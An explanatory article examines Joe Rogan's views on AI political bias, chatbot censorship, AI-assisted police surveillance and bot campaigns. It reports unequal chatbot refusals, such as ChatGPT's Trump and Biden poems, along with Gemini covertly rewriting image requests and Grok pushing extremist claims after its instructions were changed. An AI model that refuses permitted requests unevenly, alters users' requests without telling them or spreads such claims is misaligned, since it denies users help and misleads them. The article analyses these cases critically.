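# Joe Rogan on AI, political bias, censorship and control by powerful actors

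## Who Joe Rogan is and why he distrusts institutions

Joe Rogan is an American comedian, a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company, and the host of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. He often discusses artificial intelligence (AI) on the show, sometimes with people who build it and sometimes with comedians who, like him, are not experts. Several of his worries are political. He thinks ChatGPT and its rivals are politically biased, that governments and companies will use AI to watch people and influence their opinions, and that a few people will eventually control it.

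A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot is a product that lets users converse with such a model. Most well-known chatbots run on their makers' computers, where users can't access the model's files, but anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model.

### The show and its audience

The podcast began in 2009. Rogan talks with a guest without a script, usually for two or three hours. IBTimes UK's *The Joe Rogan Experience* credits the show's success partly to this consistent format and partly to the variety of guests, who draw different audiences to different episodes. Guests have included Elon Musk, the YouTuber MrBeast, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, along with many fighters, scientists and comics. The show became exclusive to the streaming company Spotify in 2020. Fortune (2024) reported that a new contract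 in 2024, worth as much as $250 million by the *Wall Street Journal*'s estimate, also made it available on YouTube and Apple.

Joe Rogan's podcast is at or near the top on each of the following measures of audience size, though its position varies. Reuters' *Spotify renews multiyear deal with podcaster Joe Rogan* (2026) reports more than 18 million followers on Spotify and over 21 million on YouTube, but followers don't necessarily listen, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Spotify renews Joe Rogan on multi-year license, price undisclosed*. Edison Research, a survey firm, ranked the show first in the United States by reach among weekly podcast listeners in the third quarter of 2026. That ranking appears in Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), despite the date in its title. Rogan was third on Apple's chart for 2026, down from first the year before. Podscribe, which measures podcast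 advertising, ranked him fifth for October, with 4.7 million listeners against 16.4 million for the true-crime show *Crime Junkie*, according to Podnews' *Podscribe Releases October 2026 Podcast Rankings* (2026). Podscribe counted only audio, however, and many people watch Rogan on video. Steven Bartlett's show has overtaken Rogan's as the video podcast with the most subscribers, according to Podnews' *Bartlett beats Rogan for most subscribed video podcast* (2026).

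Rogan's audience is mostly male. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a panel of Americans who let a research firm record what they played on YouTube and Spotify between January 2023 and October 2025. Men accounted for 83.4% of the time spent on Rogan, and the median age was 35. He was the most popular online personality among channels and creators that touch on news or politics.

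### Where the show sits politically

Rogan's record fits neither party. He spoke up for Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, in 2020, and endorsed Trump in 2024. Cartwright (2026), in *Joe Rogan Makes U-Turn as He Vows to Step Back From Politics*, reports that he attributes the change to the state of the border and a hope that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. would take on the pharmaceutical industry. He says he had never voted Republican before and has "always" been a liberal. In April 2026 he stood behind Trump in the White House as the president signed an order on psychedelic research, and Trump called him "a little bit more liberal than I am". By then Rogan had been criticising the administration for months, first over its handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Backus (2026), in *Joe Rogan's podcast drops in rankings as he takes aim at Trump*, lists the Iran war, tariffs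 and immigration raids among his later targets.

*The Joe Rogan of the left, right, and center is just …*, published by Good Authority, found that most of Rogan's 2024 episodes scored left of centre, as did the show's average, although conservative episodes clustered around the election. Melina Much, Kylan Rutherford, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker, of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, were testing the view, held by many commentators after the election, that the show was a right-wing outlet. They gathered about 30,000 transcripts, covering all the 2024 episodes of 274 popular American podcasts, and reported on six shows that had interviewed Trump. They split each transcript by speaker and used Gemini, Google's language model, to help pick out political statements and score each one from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). They then combined the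 scores into one figure per episode. Research assistants rated a subset of the statements by hand as a check.

The episode scores are a limited measure of Rogan's own politics. In podcasts that are not about politics, political statements made up at most about 4% of the total, so a few remarks on health care or hunger can determine the score of a three-hour conversation. The score also combines the host's statements with the guest's. When John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, talks about income inequality in his home region, the episode's score moves left regardless of what Rogan thinks. The scale runs from social equality and government intervention at one end to limited government and traditional values at the other, and someone who distrusts drug companies, health officials and newspapers has no obvious place on it.

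Ash and colleagues used labels that suit him better. They split the show's transcripts from December 2011 to August 2025 into 466,328 overlapping passages of 256 words and had one of OpenAI's language models label each one. Only 8.5% of the passages had any political slant, compared with a third to two thirds of passages on nine cable news programmes. Most of the slanted material was populist, meaning it set the people against an elite in moral terms. Left-wing populism was more common until 2021. Right-wing populism then overtook it and peaked around the 2024 election. Each cable programme kept to a single political line in at least 81% of its months, while Rogan's show went back and forth.

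For 2024, the NYU team has the show leaning left, while Ash's team has it at its most right-populist. The different scales probably account for much of the gap, since an attack on public health officials can count as right-wing populism for Ash's team, while a plea for universal health care moves the NYU average left. Neither team's totals separate Rogan from his guests. The populism finding is more useful for understanding his views on AI, because the hostility to an elite continued through the change of sides, although it was directed at a different elite.

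There is some evidence that the small amount of politics on Rogan's podcast influences how listeners vote. Ash and colleagues found that young men spend more time on the podcast when the UFC holds an event in their county, and used those events to test for an effect on voting. In primaries where Rogan favoured Trump, an event widened the gap between young men and young women in Republican voting by about 2.5 percentage points, relative to the same gap among older voters. In primaries where he favoured Sanders, it narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points. UFC events could affect voting in ways unrelated to Rogan, and Trump has his own ties to the sport, but those ties would not explain a shift towards the Democrats in the Sanders years.

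### Spotify in 2022, YouTube in 2024

Rogan was already suspicious of the people who run information systems when ChatGPT came out. Two disputes over his own show give a fair idea of how he reasons.

The first began in December 2021, while Spotify had exclusive rights to the show. Rogan interviewed Peter McCullough, a cardiologist, and Robert Malone, a scientist who had worked on early mRNA research, both critics of the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. Post Alley's *Why Joe Rogan Matters* (2022) put American deaths from the disease at 62,000 in the four weeks before it was published. About 270 people in medicine, science and public health signed a letter asking Spotify to act on misinformation. Neil Young and Joni Mitchell pulled their music, and more artists followed. *Science Vs*, another podcast, promised to do the fact-checking that Spotify would not, according to a Fortune headline on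 1 February 2022.

Rogan also made such claims himself. In Outside the Beltway's *Joe Rogan, Experienced*, a listener reports that within minutes of the start of an episode with the comedian Jim Gaffigan, Rogan said that masks do not work and that tests give a lot of false positives.

Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, answered on 30 January 2022. The company published its content rules and promised to put an advisory on every podcast episode about COVID-19, linking to information from health authorities. It left the interviews up, and Ek wrote that he did not want Spotify to be a censor. Rogan replied in an Instagram video. He accepted the advisories and said he would try harder to have on experts who disagreed with his more controversial guests. But he objected to the word "misinformation". He argued that social media companies had until recently removed people for saying that the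 vaccinated could still catch and spread the virus, and that everyone now accepted this.

Rogan had a point about that example, since official advice did change as evidence came in, and some platforms had policed claims that later turned out to be true or at least arguable. But the fact that vaccinated people can catch COVID-19 is not an argument against a vaccine that makes them much less likely to die of it, and revising advice in light of new evidence does not show that an agency lied. Rogan tends to treat corrections as signs that someone was hiding the truth the first time.

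The second dispute was about YouTube's search. Rogan released his interview with Trump on 25 October 2024, less than two weeks before the election. Within days, people complained that they could not find the full video by searching YouTube. Rogan posted it in full on X, the platform Musk owns, citing the trouble with search. He later accused YouTube of hiding the interview. YouTube said its search had a fault, which it fixed.

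A user who searches for two very famous names and doesn't find the interview can't tell whether the cause was a fault or a decision, because nothing on the screen gives the reason. The interview still drew tens of millions of views on YouTube within days, so any attempt to bury it was ineffective. That weakens the charge but doesn't disprove it, because the complaint was about search and many of those viewers could have arrived by other routes. The case does show that a single company's ranking software can make a major political interview hard to find in the last days of a campaign, by accident or otherwise. Rogan goes further and infers intent from the timing and his low opinion of the company.

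In both cases, Rogan suspects that whoever controls a channel of information will use that control. He does not apply this suspicion evenly. In the 2022 dispute, Spotify had more power over his show than any other company and faced heavy public pressure to use it, but it kept him on. It also had a great deal of money at stake. When the two sides renewed their contract in October 2026, he called the partnership "an amazing fit" (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify and Joe Rogan Continue Partnership With New Multiyear Deal*). He seems, understandably, less suspicious of owners who have treated him well, but his own experience is a poor guide to how they might treat somebody else.

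Rogan's distrust has recently spread to politics itself. On 1 December 2026, after the comedian Bobby Lee suggested that he should be president, Rogan said, "I don't even want to talk about politics anymore on the podcast." He called it "a dirty business" and said he no longer wanted politicians on, except for "a few good people" he would still like to talk to. Cartwright reads this as a wish to step back rather than a firm commitment, which seems right given the exception. If Rogan did stop talking about politics entirely, he would also have to drop much of what he says about AI, because government surveillance and AI regulation are political topics.

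### How to read what he says

Rogan has made nearly all his comments about AI in long conversations, often while guessing. He exaggerates for a laugh and may drop an idea ten minutes later. A "what if" from him is decent evidence that something worries him, but much weaker evidence that he believes it will happen.

Transcripts of the show also contain errors. Most come from speech-recognition software, which gets names wrong and can drop a "not". Many do not mark who is speaking, so it is easy to attribute one man's sentence to the other when two people talk over each other for three hours. Some of these mistakes are tolerable in large-scale counts but not in a single quotation, so the recording is the authority for anything that matters.

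The most common error is to treat a guest's claim as Rogan's. Current Affairs' *On Experiencing Joe Rogan* (2022) describes an episode in which guest Randall Carlson suggested that geologists and archaeologists were concealing evidence for Atlantis. Rogan seemed astounded. The magazine's writer doubted that he came away believing in Atlantis, but suspected that he was left unsure. In much of the show, Rogan encourages guests with "wow" or "that's crazy" without committing himself to their claims. A claim becomes his when he states it in his own voice, argues for it, or brings it up again with someone else. By that test, Rogan's own claims include the remarks about masks and false positives but not the claim about Atlantis.

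## Chatbots with a political slant

Rogan made his main political complaint about chatbots in 2023. "It's not like it's apolitical. It is very political," he said of ChatGPT on his podcast, in remarks quoted at length by EssentiallySports. He said it refused to discuss certain subjects, had a fixed narrative about some people and events, and wouldn't criticise certain people, but "if you ask it to criticize Donald Trump, it will go ham." EssentiallySports repeated the quotation in a piece on episode #2076, a conversation with the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and added that Rogan thinks ChatGPT presents itself as having no political agenda. The article with the longer quotation doesn't name a guest or an episode, so it is unclear when he first said it.

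Rogan makes two separate charges. One is political slant, a consistent tendency to favour one side, and the other is unequal refusal, where a chatbot declines a request about one politician but grants the same request about another. In the quoted remarks he doesn't say whom ChatGPT protects or what prompts anyone used, but other people were publishing examples at the time.

### The Trump and Biden poems

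The best-known example came from a tweet on 1 February 2023. Someone had asked ChatGPT for a poem about Trump's positive attributes, and it declined to get into politics. It then wrote one about Joe Biden. The tweet got 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* (2023). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, called the result "a serious concern".

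The poem is a clear case of unequal refusal, but it concerns praise, and Rogan was talking about criticism. An example from January 2023 fits his complaint better. The blogger Patterico quotes a writer named Hochman, who asked ChatGPT for a story about how Biden is corrupt. ChatGPT refused, partly on the grounds that Biden is a public figure, but it wrote a detailed story when asked for the same thing about Trump, who is also a public figure.

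OpenAI's staff told Semafor that ChatGPT was refusing some questions it should have answered, and that they couldn't fully explain why. They said nobody had trained it to avoid Trump or written a rule telling it to. One possible explanation was that the people grading its answers had marked down inflammatory ones. Since so much of the writing about Trump online is abusive, ChatGPT may have learned to treat his name as a warning sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working to make the default settings more neutral and that this was "harder than it sounds". Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had collected examples of left-wing answers, thought engineers appeared to have written some of the disclaimers by hand.

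The insiders had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, and their denial that there was a "rule about Trump" doesn't rule out that the graders' own politics affected what they marked down. Still, a company that wanted to protect Biden is unlikely to choose a method this easy to detect.

Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a repeat of the test with a simpler request for a poem about each president. ChatGPT still refused to write about Trump in mid-April 2023, but it wrote the poem in early May. OpenAI may have changed something in between, or the difference may have been chance, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same request differently on another day. A single screenshot is therefore not reliable evidence that a chatbot is biased or that it is unbiased.

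The Brookings researchers also looked for slant in the answers ChatGPT did give. When they asked whether each man was a good president, ChatGPT began both answers by professing neutrality, but it listed "notable accomplishments" only for Biden. They then gave it political statements, each in a new conversation, and told it to consider only facts and reply "Support" or "Not support". They tested two opposite versions of every statement, three times each. ChatGPT supported the claims that undocumented immigrants benefit American society, that single-payer healthcare and a ban on semi-automatic weapons would be beneficial, and that abortion should be a woman's right. It rejected the opposite versions of these claims.

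ChatGPT contradicted itself on other subjects. It did not support the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy, or the statement that it would be bad policy, and it did the same with "stand your ground" gun laws. Anyone who tried only one version of the statement would have thought ChatGPT had a firm opinion. It is also odd to demand a factual verdict on whether abortion should be a right. But the consistent answers leaned left often enough that Rogan's charge of slant was fair for the ChatGPT of early 2023. A few real examples support his charge that it refused requests unequally, though at least one of them had disappeared by May.

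### Where slant comes from

"Bias" and "censorship" can refer to at least four different things that happen at different stages of making a chatbot.

A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and it picks up the opinions that are common there. According to Brookings, the training text for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was 60% material gathered across the web, 22% a more selective set of web pages, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. People who write books and web pages are not a representative sample of voters, so the text can have a political slant that nobody intended.

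Human raters then compare or grade the model's answers, and the company trains it further to make the kind they prefer more likely. This can move a model's politics a long way. David Rozado, a researcher, built a chatbot he called RightWingGPT to show how easily a company or a political group could do it, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*. Altman has said that the raters' bias is the one that makes him most nervous. He answered "One hundred percent" when an interviewer asked whether a company's employees could also affect a system's bias.

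Refusal rules are more deliberate, because a company decides which requests its chatbot should decline, then trains it to do so or adds written instructions at the start of every conversation. A neutrally worded rule can still produce unequal refusals if the model applies it more readily to one name than another.

An output filter is separate software that checks an answer after the model has produced it and can block or delete it, even if the model did not refuse to answer.

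"Censorship" is a reasonable word for a refusal rule or output filter that a company aims at political content, but a poor one for a slant that came from the training text. The remedies also differ, since a company can quickly switch off a filter but can't easily remove the opinions in billions of web pages. If OpenAI's staff were right, the poem refusal happened because the model applied what raters had taught it about abusive language too widely.

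### Gemini's historical images

Google's chatbot Gemini gave Rogan a much stronger case. In February 2024 users found that it drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour and German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. It also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white men. Google suspended the feature on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*) and apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" (quoted in Gilliard, 2024, *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*).

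The cause doesn't quite match any of the four. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explains that Gemini was rewriting users' requests before they reached the image generator, to make the pictures more diverse. Like a refusal rule, this reflected the company's choice about what users should get, but it changed the request rather than the answer, and users couldn't see it happening. Google said it had "tuned" the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, according to Blood (2024).

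Rogan has discussed the images at least twice. In March 2024 he told the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that the first version of Google's system was "ideologically captured", as HotAir's *Joe Rogan and Jonathan Haidt Discuss Google Gemini and Structural Stupidity* (2024) reports. Haidt called the launch irresponsible but blamed what he calls "structural stupidity". He thinks clever people at Google, like those at universities, didn't dare to question anything connected with diversity. HotAir's writer explains that in a captured company everyone believes in the policy, while in Haidt's version some engineers can see that it will end badly and keep quiet.

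Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-created the early web browser Mosaic and has been on Rogan's show several times, goes further than either of them. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that such results were "100% intentional", as UnHerd reported. He is right about the policy, since somebody at Google decided to add diversity to people's requests. But that doesn't mean anyone wanted images of Black Nazis, which served no political cause and humiliated the company within weeks of the launch. Haidt's explanation accounts for both the policy and the absurd result without requiring a conspiracy.

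### Doyle's deleted answer

Rogan brought the images up again in February 2026 with Andrew Doyle, a British writer and comedian who had just told him a story about ChatGPT. Doyle was looking for an old news report about a man in Britain who had raped a 13-year-old girl. Doyle said the judge had spared the man prison because his religious schooling had left him sexually naive. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Joe Rogan Podcast 2448 w/ Andrew Doyle*, he says that ChatGPT found the case, showed the text for about five seconds, then replaced it with a message that the material might violate its terms of service. When he objected that the report was public, ChatGPT produced the answer and deleted it again. It responded that it would stop, but then did the same thing. Doyle concluded that ChatGPT was hiding a story that people might see as anti-immigrant.

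An output filter can make text appear and then vanish like this. It would also explain why text was deleted after the model said it wouldn't be. The model writes the reply but doesn't control the filter, so it can't guarantee that nothing will be deleted. Its explanation may have been unfounded too.

Doyle infers a political motive, but the answer more likely disappeared because it described the rape of a child. AI companies very strictly filter text that combines sex and children, whatever the religion of the people involved. Doyle's next example supports this reading. ChatGPT had refused to translate a sexually explicit passage about the emperor Tiberius by the Roman historian Suetonius, which has nothing to do with modern immigration. A fair test would be to ask for a similar case with a Christian offender, and then for a story that embarrasses supporters of immigration but contains no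 sex. Doyle would be right if only the second answer disappeared.

His suspicion has some basis, because political output filters exist. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, told the *Guardian* that it would start to answer questions about free speech in China and then erase its answers.

Rogan wondered whether the same thing would happen in America and suggested trying the search on Perplexity, an AI search engine. He seemed to doubt that Perplexity would behave the same way. He then called the deletion "crazy" and asked how long the text had stayed up, but he didn't adopt Doyle's explanation in his own words. Nobody tried the search on Perplexity, because they weren't sure which article Doyle had been looking for and the conversation moved on.

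Perplexity advertises on the show. The notes for this episode, The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2448*, contain a promotion for the company with a link in Rogan's name, as do the notes for the later episode #2534, which appear on Anghami's *#2010*. Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Accidentally Put His AI Sponsor on the Spot* points out the awkwardness and describes another episode, in which Rogan used Perplexity to check the musician John Mellencamp's claims about the Civil War and its answer contradicted them. Rogan thinks chatbots push a narrative, yet he uses one to check claims and is paid by the company that makes it. None of this shows that the sponsor influences his opinions.

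### Andreessen's case for open models

Andreessen offered a theory that supports Rogan's complaint in a June 2023 essay, a few weeks before he appeared on the show. He argued that even trying to block only "egregiously terrible" content puts a company on a "slippery slope", because outside groups will keep demanding more suppression. Gordon (2023) noted in Fortune that Andreessen compared limits on AI to earlier fights over social media moderation but gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Gordon also reported his concession that every platform needs some restrictions, which means that he too would draw a line somewhere.

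Andreessen talked to Rogan that July. Rogan asked whether the government would try to regulate open-source AI if people came to see it as a serious threat. "Well that's the threat," Andreessen replied (TheBlaze, *Watch Joe Rogan's face as tech legend shares dark plans*, 2023). Rogan said in the same exchange that the government already had control over Facebook and Twitter. In his interview with Weiss, Andreessen said he thinks the stakes are higher than they were with social media because AI will be the "control layer" for schools, health care and government, so whoever sets its politics will affect all of them.

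An open-weight model would solve some of these problems. People who run one on their own computers can leave out the output filter and retrain the model to remove many of its refusals. But the model keeps the opinions it absorbed from its training text and raters until someone trains them out, and most users never will. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in how governments regulate them.

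In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, May 2026), Andreessen returned to the subject and this time said that Chinese and American models each carry the values of their makers. On this view every model has a slant, which is a better account than the censorship theory, in which left-wing employees impose one on an otherwise neutral machine. It also complicates his case for openness, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

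His remedy is to ask a chatbot for the best case on both sides. This is easy, and it works well on a question such as gun control, where the user already knows there are two sides. It helps less when the slant comes from which facts an answer includes, and it doesn't help when a filter deletes the answer. It could make things worse on some factual questions by producing a polished defence of a weak position.

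Rogan asked whether AI could get past ideology altogether. His 2023 complaint that ChatGPT was "not looking at just information objectively" had assumed that it could. A chatbot can become more accurate, but facts alone can't determine how much inequality a country should tolerate. Even deciding to present two views equally requires judging which views deserve it. The Brookings researchers concluded that an "unbiased" chatbot is impossible because people disagree about what is neutral. A chatbot that treats both parties' supporters alike is a more modest aim, and researchers can measure progress towards it.

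### Newer measurements

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, an independent study of 24 models. Each model answered 30 political questions, and about 10,000 Americans made more than 180,000 judgements of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant, and people saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted, which gives some support to Andreessen's idea that users can ask for balance. But the study measures how people perceive the answers, and they can perceive an accurate answer as partisan.

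Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested for a bias closer to Rogan's charge of unequal refusal. *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes giving models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay for the Democratic position on health care and another for the Republican one. Models scored well if they put equal effort into both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Musk's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude to grade the answers, which is a reason for some caution about its own models' scores, although two competitors' models scored higher.

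The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when someone asks it a question. Rogan's complaint about slant had therefore held up fairly well by 2025, though most leading chatbots now treated the two sides more evenly than ChatGPT had with the poems. The companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

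### Grok and the order against "woke AI"

Musk has promoted Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, as an alternative to "woke" competitors. Grok has given the clearest examples of what Rogan says he fears. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised. In both cases a few lines of text changed what Grok said to people all over the world. Grok scored well in Anthropic's test a few months later, but nobody can predict from a test of ordinary requests how an owner will later change a chatbot's instructions.

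Rogan spoke with Doyle after these incidents. Doyle said that AI might reflect the bias of the people who create it, then added, "I know Grok is very different." Rogan said, "Yeah." He says that often, so it is weak evidence of a double standard. But he didn't ask whose values Grok reflects, and he is quick to bring up Google's. Musk is a regular guest. Rogan was similarly trusting of Spotify after it stood by him, while he suspected YouTube of burying his Trump interview.

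The US government has also taken up the complaint. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that gets in the way of accurate answers. One of its examples is a model, recognisably Gemini, that changed the race of the Founding Fathers and the Vikings.

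The order doesn't tell companies what to offer the public. Brookings argued in 2023 that the First Amendment prevents the government from regulating a chatbot's political bias, but the government has more freedom as a customer. It is a very large customer, and a company may find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than to keep a separate version for the government. A buyer can reasonably demand accuracy, but neutrality is harder to require because the officials who enforce the rule must decide what counts as neutral, and this order names a dogma of the left and none of the right. Someone who shares Rogan's dislike of Gemini's pictures might welcome the order, but a later president could keep the procurement rule and change the list of forbidden ideas.

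## AI used to watch people and steer opinion

Governments also buy AI to watch people. In September 2026 Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril that AI was like George Orwell's *1984*, but "on steroids". *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026) quotes only those two words of the comparison directly. Rogan then moved straight to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and the power grid, so the remark is not much of an argument about surveillance. The comparison is still useful because the telescreens in Orwell's novel both watch people and broadcast propaganda at them. AI can do either job without the other, and Rogan has talked about both in more detail elsewhere.

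### Flock and the tamper-proof log

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars. Its software reads the number plates and uses AI to recognise features such as make and colour. Police can search images from their own cameras and those of other departments that share access, so an officer in one town may be able to see where somebody drove in another state.

Rogan and Andreessen discussed Flock in May 2026. Andreessen called it "one of our companies". His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had led a $275 million investment in it the year before. The firm's introduction to the conversation says Andreessen expects AI's long-term impact to be "overwhelmingly positive" despite public fear about surveillance. Rogan asked about abuse and suggested a tamper-proof log, which would presumably keep a record of every search that no police chief could delete.

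Flock already records who searched, when, and for what stated reason, and those records have exposed some abuses. In 2024 the *Wichita Eagle* reported that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, had looked up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. He entered false reasons, and the searches went on for months. Officers can type any reason into the log, so he didn't need to tamper with it.

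A Texas case shows a limit of Rogan's proposal. In May 2025 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that an officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later obtained records showing that his office had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The log worked as intended, since the officer gave the reason and reporters found it. But the sheriff defended the search, and logging searches doesn't settle what police should be looking for.

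*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) links to another 404 Media report, in which police used Flock to track a man across state lines and create a pretext to search his car for cannabis. A warrant would be a stronger safeguard than a log, because a judge must approve the search beforehand. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, argues in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that governments use surveillance contractors partly to "sidestep warrant requirements". In the same discussion, the reporter Sam Biddle says people across "the entire political spectrum" hate Flock's cameras. So Rogan's unease about them doesn't place him on the left or the right.

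### Why AI changes surveillance

Cameras and bulk data collection are much older than ChatGPT. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), says AI adds the ability to make sense of the recordings and data. London is full of cameras, but hardly anyone watches the recordings. The NSA, the American electronic spying agency, wanted to "collect it all" but couldn't analyse that much data in real time. When Congress asked for successes, the agency could point only to a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

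Ball thinks language models remove this limit. He imagines federal agents preparing for protests in an American city. They legally buy commercial data and use it to connect anonymous accounts to real names, perhaps because someone once logged in to a delivery service with a social media account. AI-run personas with months of posting history join the protesters' private chat groups and report the protesters' plans. Facial recognition then picks out particular people in the street.

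He calls this a near-future hypothetical, but says all the necessary technology is already widely used. That makes Rogan's fear reasonable, although it isn't evidence that the FBI runs such personas. Ball argues more broadly that inefficiency used to protect people. The philosopher Seth Lazar tells him that individual rights survive for now thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence". If this is right, people who trusted the government not to read their messages were often protected by its lack of staff.

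### ShotSpotter and the household robot

Rogan was less wary of ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones and software to detect gunshots and send police to the scene. He defended it against the criticism that 88.72% of its alerts led police to no gun crime. That figure appears to come from a study of Chicago from July 2019 to April 2021 by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm, and is usually rounded to 89%. Chicago's inspector general, using a slightly different period, found evidence of a gun-related offence in 9.1% of about 50,000 alerts.

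The figure counts some correct alerts as failures, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. For example, someone can fire into the air and drive off before the police arrive, leaving no victim and no shell casing that anyone finds. Alerts set off by fireworks and backfiring engines count as failures too, and the figure can't separate them from real shots. The company's claim of 97% accuracy can err the other way and count false alarms as correct, because it relies on police to report mistakes, and officers who find nothing usually can't tell whether there was one.

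The figure does show that police went into neighbourhoods tens of thousands of times expecting someone with a gun, and found no gun crime. Those trips take time away from other calls. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that after Chicago introduced ShotSpotter, officers reached emergency calls nearly two minutes later on average. Eric Piza and colleagues at Northeastern University studied the system in Chicago and Kansas City and found that police collected more ballistic evidence with it, but shootings did not fall. Rogan can reasonably say that the 88.72% figure doesn't prove the machine useless, but he would need different evidence to show that it makes people safer.

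Rogan's position shifts when the subject is crime. He asked what officials might do with Flock's power, but when he discussed ShotSpotter he gave more weight to what criminals might do if police didn't have it. One good reason to treat the two differently is that a gunshot detector locates a noise, while a camera network can reconstruct a person's movements over weeks. But police also use Flock to fight crime, including to find stolen cars and kidnapped children, so if a good purpose is enough to excuse ShotSpotter's errors, it should count for something with Flock. The question of how officials might abuse the technology also applies to ShotSpotter's street microphones.

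Rogan later pictured household robots watching people for the government. Home cameras provide a modest precedent. In 2022 Amazon told Senator Ed Markey that it had given footage from its Ring doorbells to police 11 times that year without the owners' consent, in what it considered emergencies. A robot would capture far more than a doorbell, and the government could ask the company that stores the recordings for them without having to build or plant the robot itself.

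### The 80% estimate

Rogan's worries about AI steering opinion mostly concern bots, automated accounts that pose as people. In July 2025 he told Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, that he had been using social media less. According to the transcript in Speak's *#2345*, this was partly because he felt that "a giant percentage of the discourse" was "artificial or at least generated".

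On episode #2290, Rogan told the comedian Michael Kosta that a former FBI agent had examined interactions on Twitter and put the share of bots at up to 80%. He rejected outright the 5% figure Twitter gave when Musk was buying it (Sportskeeda). He was more careful in September 2025, when he repeated the 80% figure to the actor Matthew McConaughey but added, "I don't know if he's right" (EssentiallySports).

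The former agent is Dan Woods, who made the estimate in 2022 on the blog of F5, a company that sells protection against bots. Woods was talking about the share of accounts that are bots, but Rogan has applied the number to interactions and to online arguing. Most accounts could be bots while people write nearly everything that anyone reads, or a few very busy bots could write most of the replies on a site where most accounts belong to humans. Twitter's 5% was the share of fake or spam accounts among only the daily users it could show ads to.

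Musk had a strong incentive to find a high number in 2022, because he was trying to get out of buying Twitter. The company's lawyers told the court that two firms working for him had put the share at 11% and 5.3%. Those estimates predate the spread of cheap language models, which make convincing bots much easier to run, so the true share could be much higher now. But the 80% figure also dates from 2022, so it isn't evidence of a recent surge in AI.

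### Who runs the bots

Rogan told McConaughey, "It's AI forcing us to argue." He then corrected himself, saying that human beings were probably programming it and that some of the accounts were people in "some sort of a factory somewhere in Pakistan or whatever". He said the purpose was "to disrupt democracy, to make us lose faith in our system." EssentiallySports reports that he also named China and Russia as major players and acknowledged that America does the same to other countries.

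The correction matters because someone pays for a bot campaign to get something they want, and that person is easier to regulate or punish than "AI" is. Biddle says in The Intercept that people who ascribe motives to AI are "letting Sam Altman off the hook". Governments do run bot campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines, so Rogan's remark about his own country has some basis.

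Rogan is less careful when a friend is the target. EssentiallySports' *Joe Rogan Accuses the US Government of Targeting Elon Musk With Bots* quotes him on accounts that, after Musk took over Twitter, all asked whether one man should have so much power. They looked like regular people, he said, "But they clearly weren't." Many accounts posting the same sentence is decent evidence of coordination, though people also copy slogans from each other. It doesn't show who organised the posts, so it doesn't support Rogan's "I guarantee it" about the US government.

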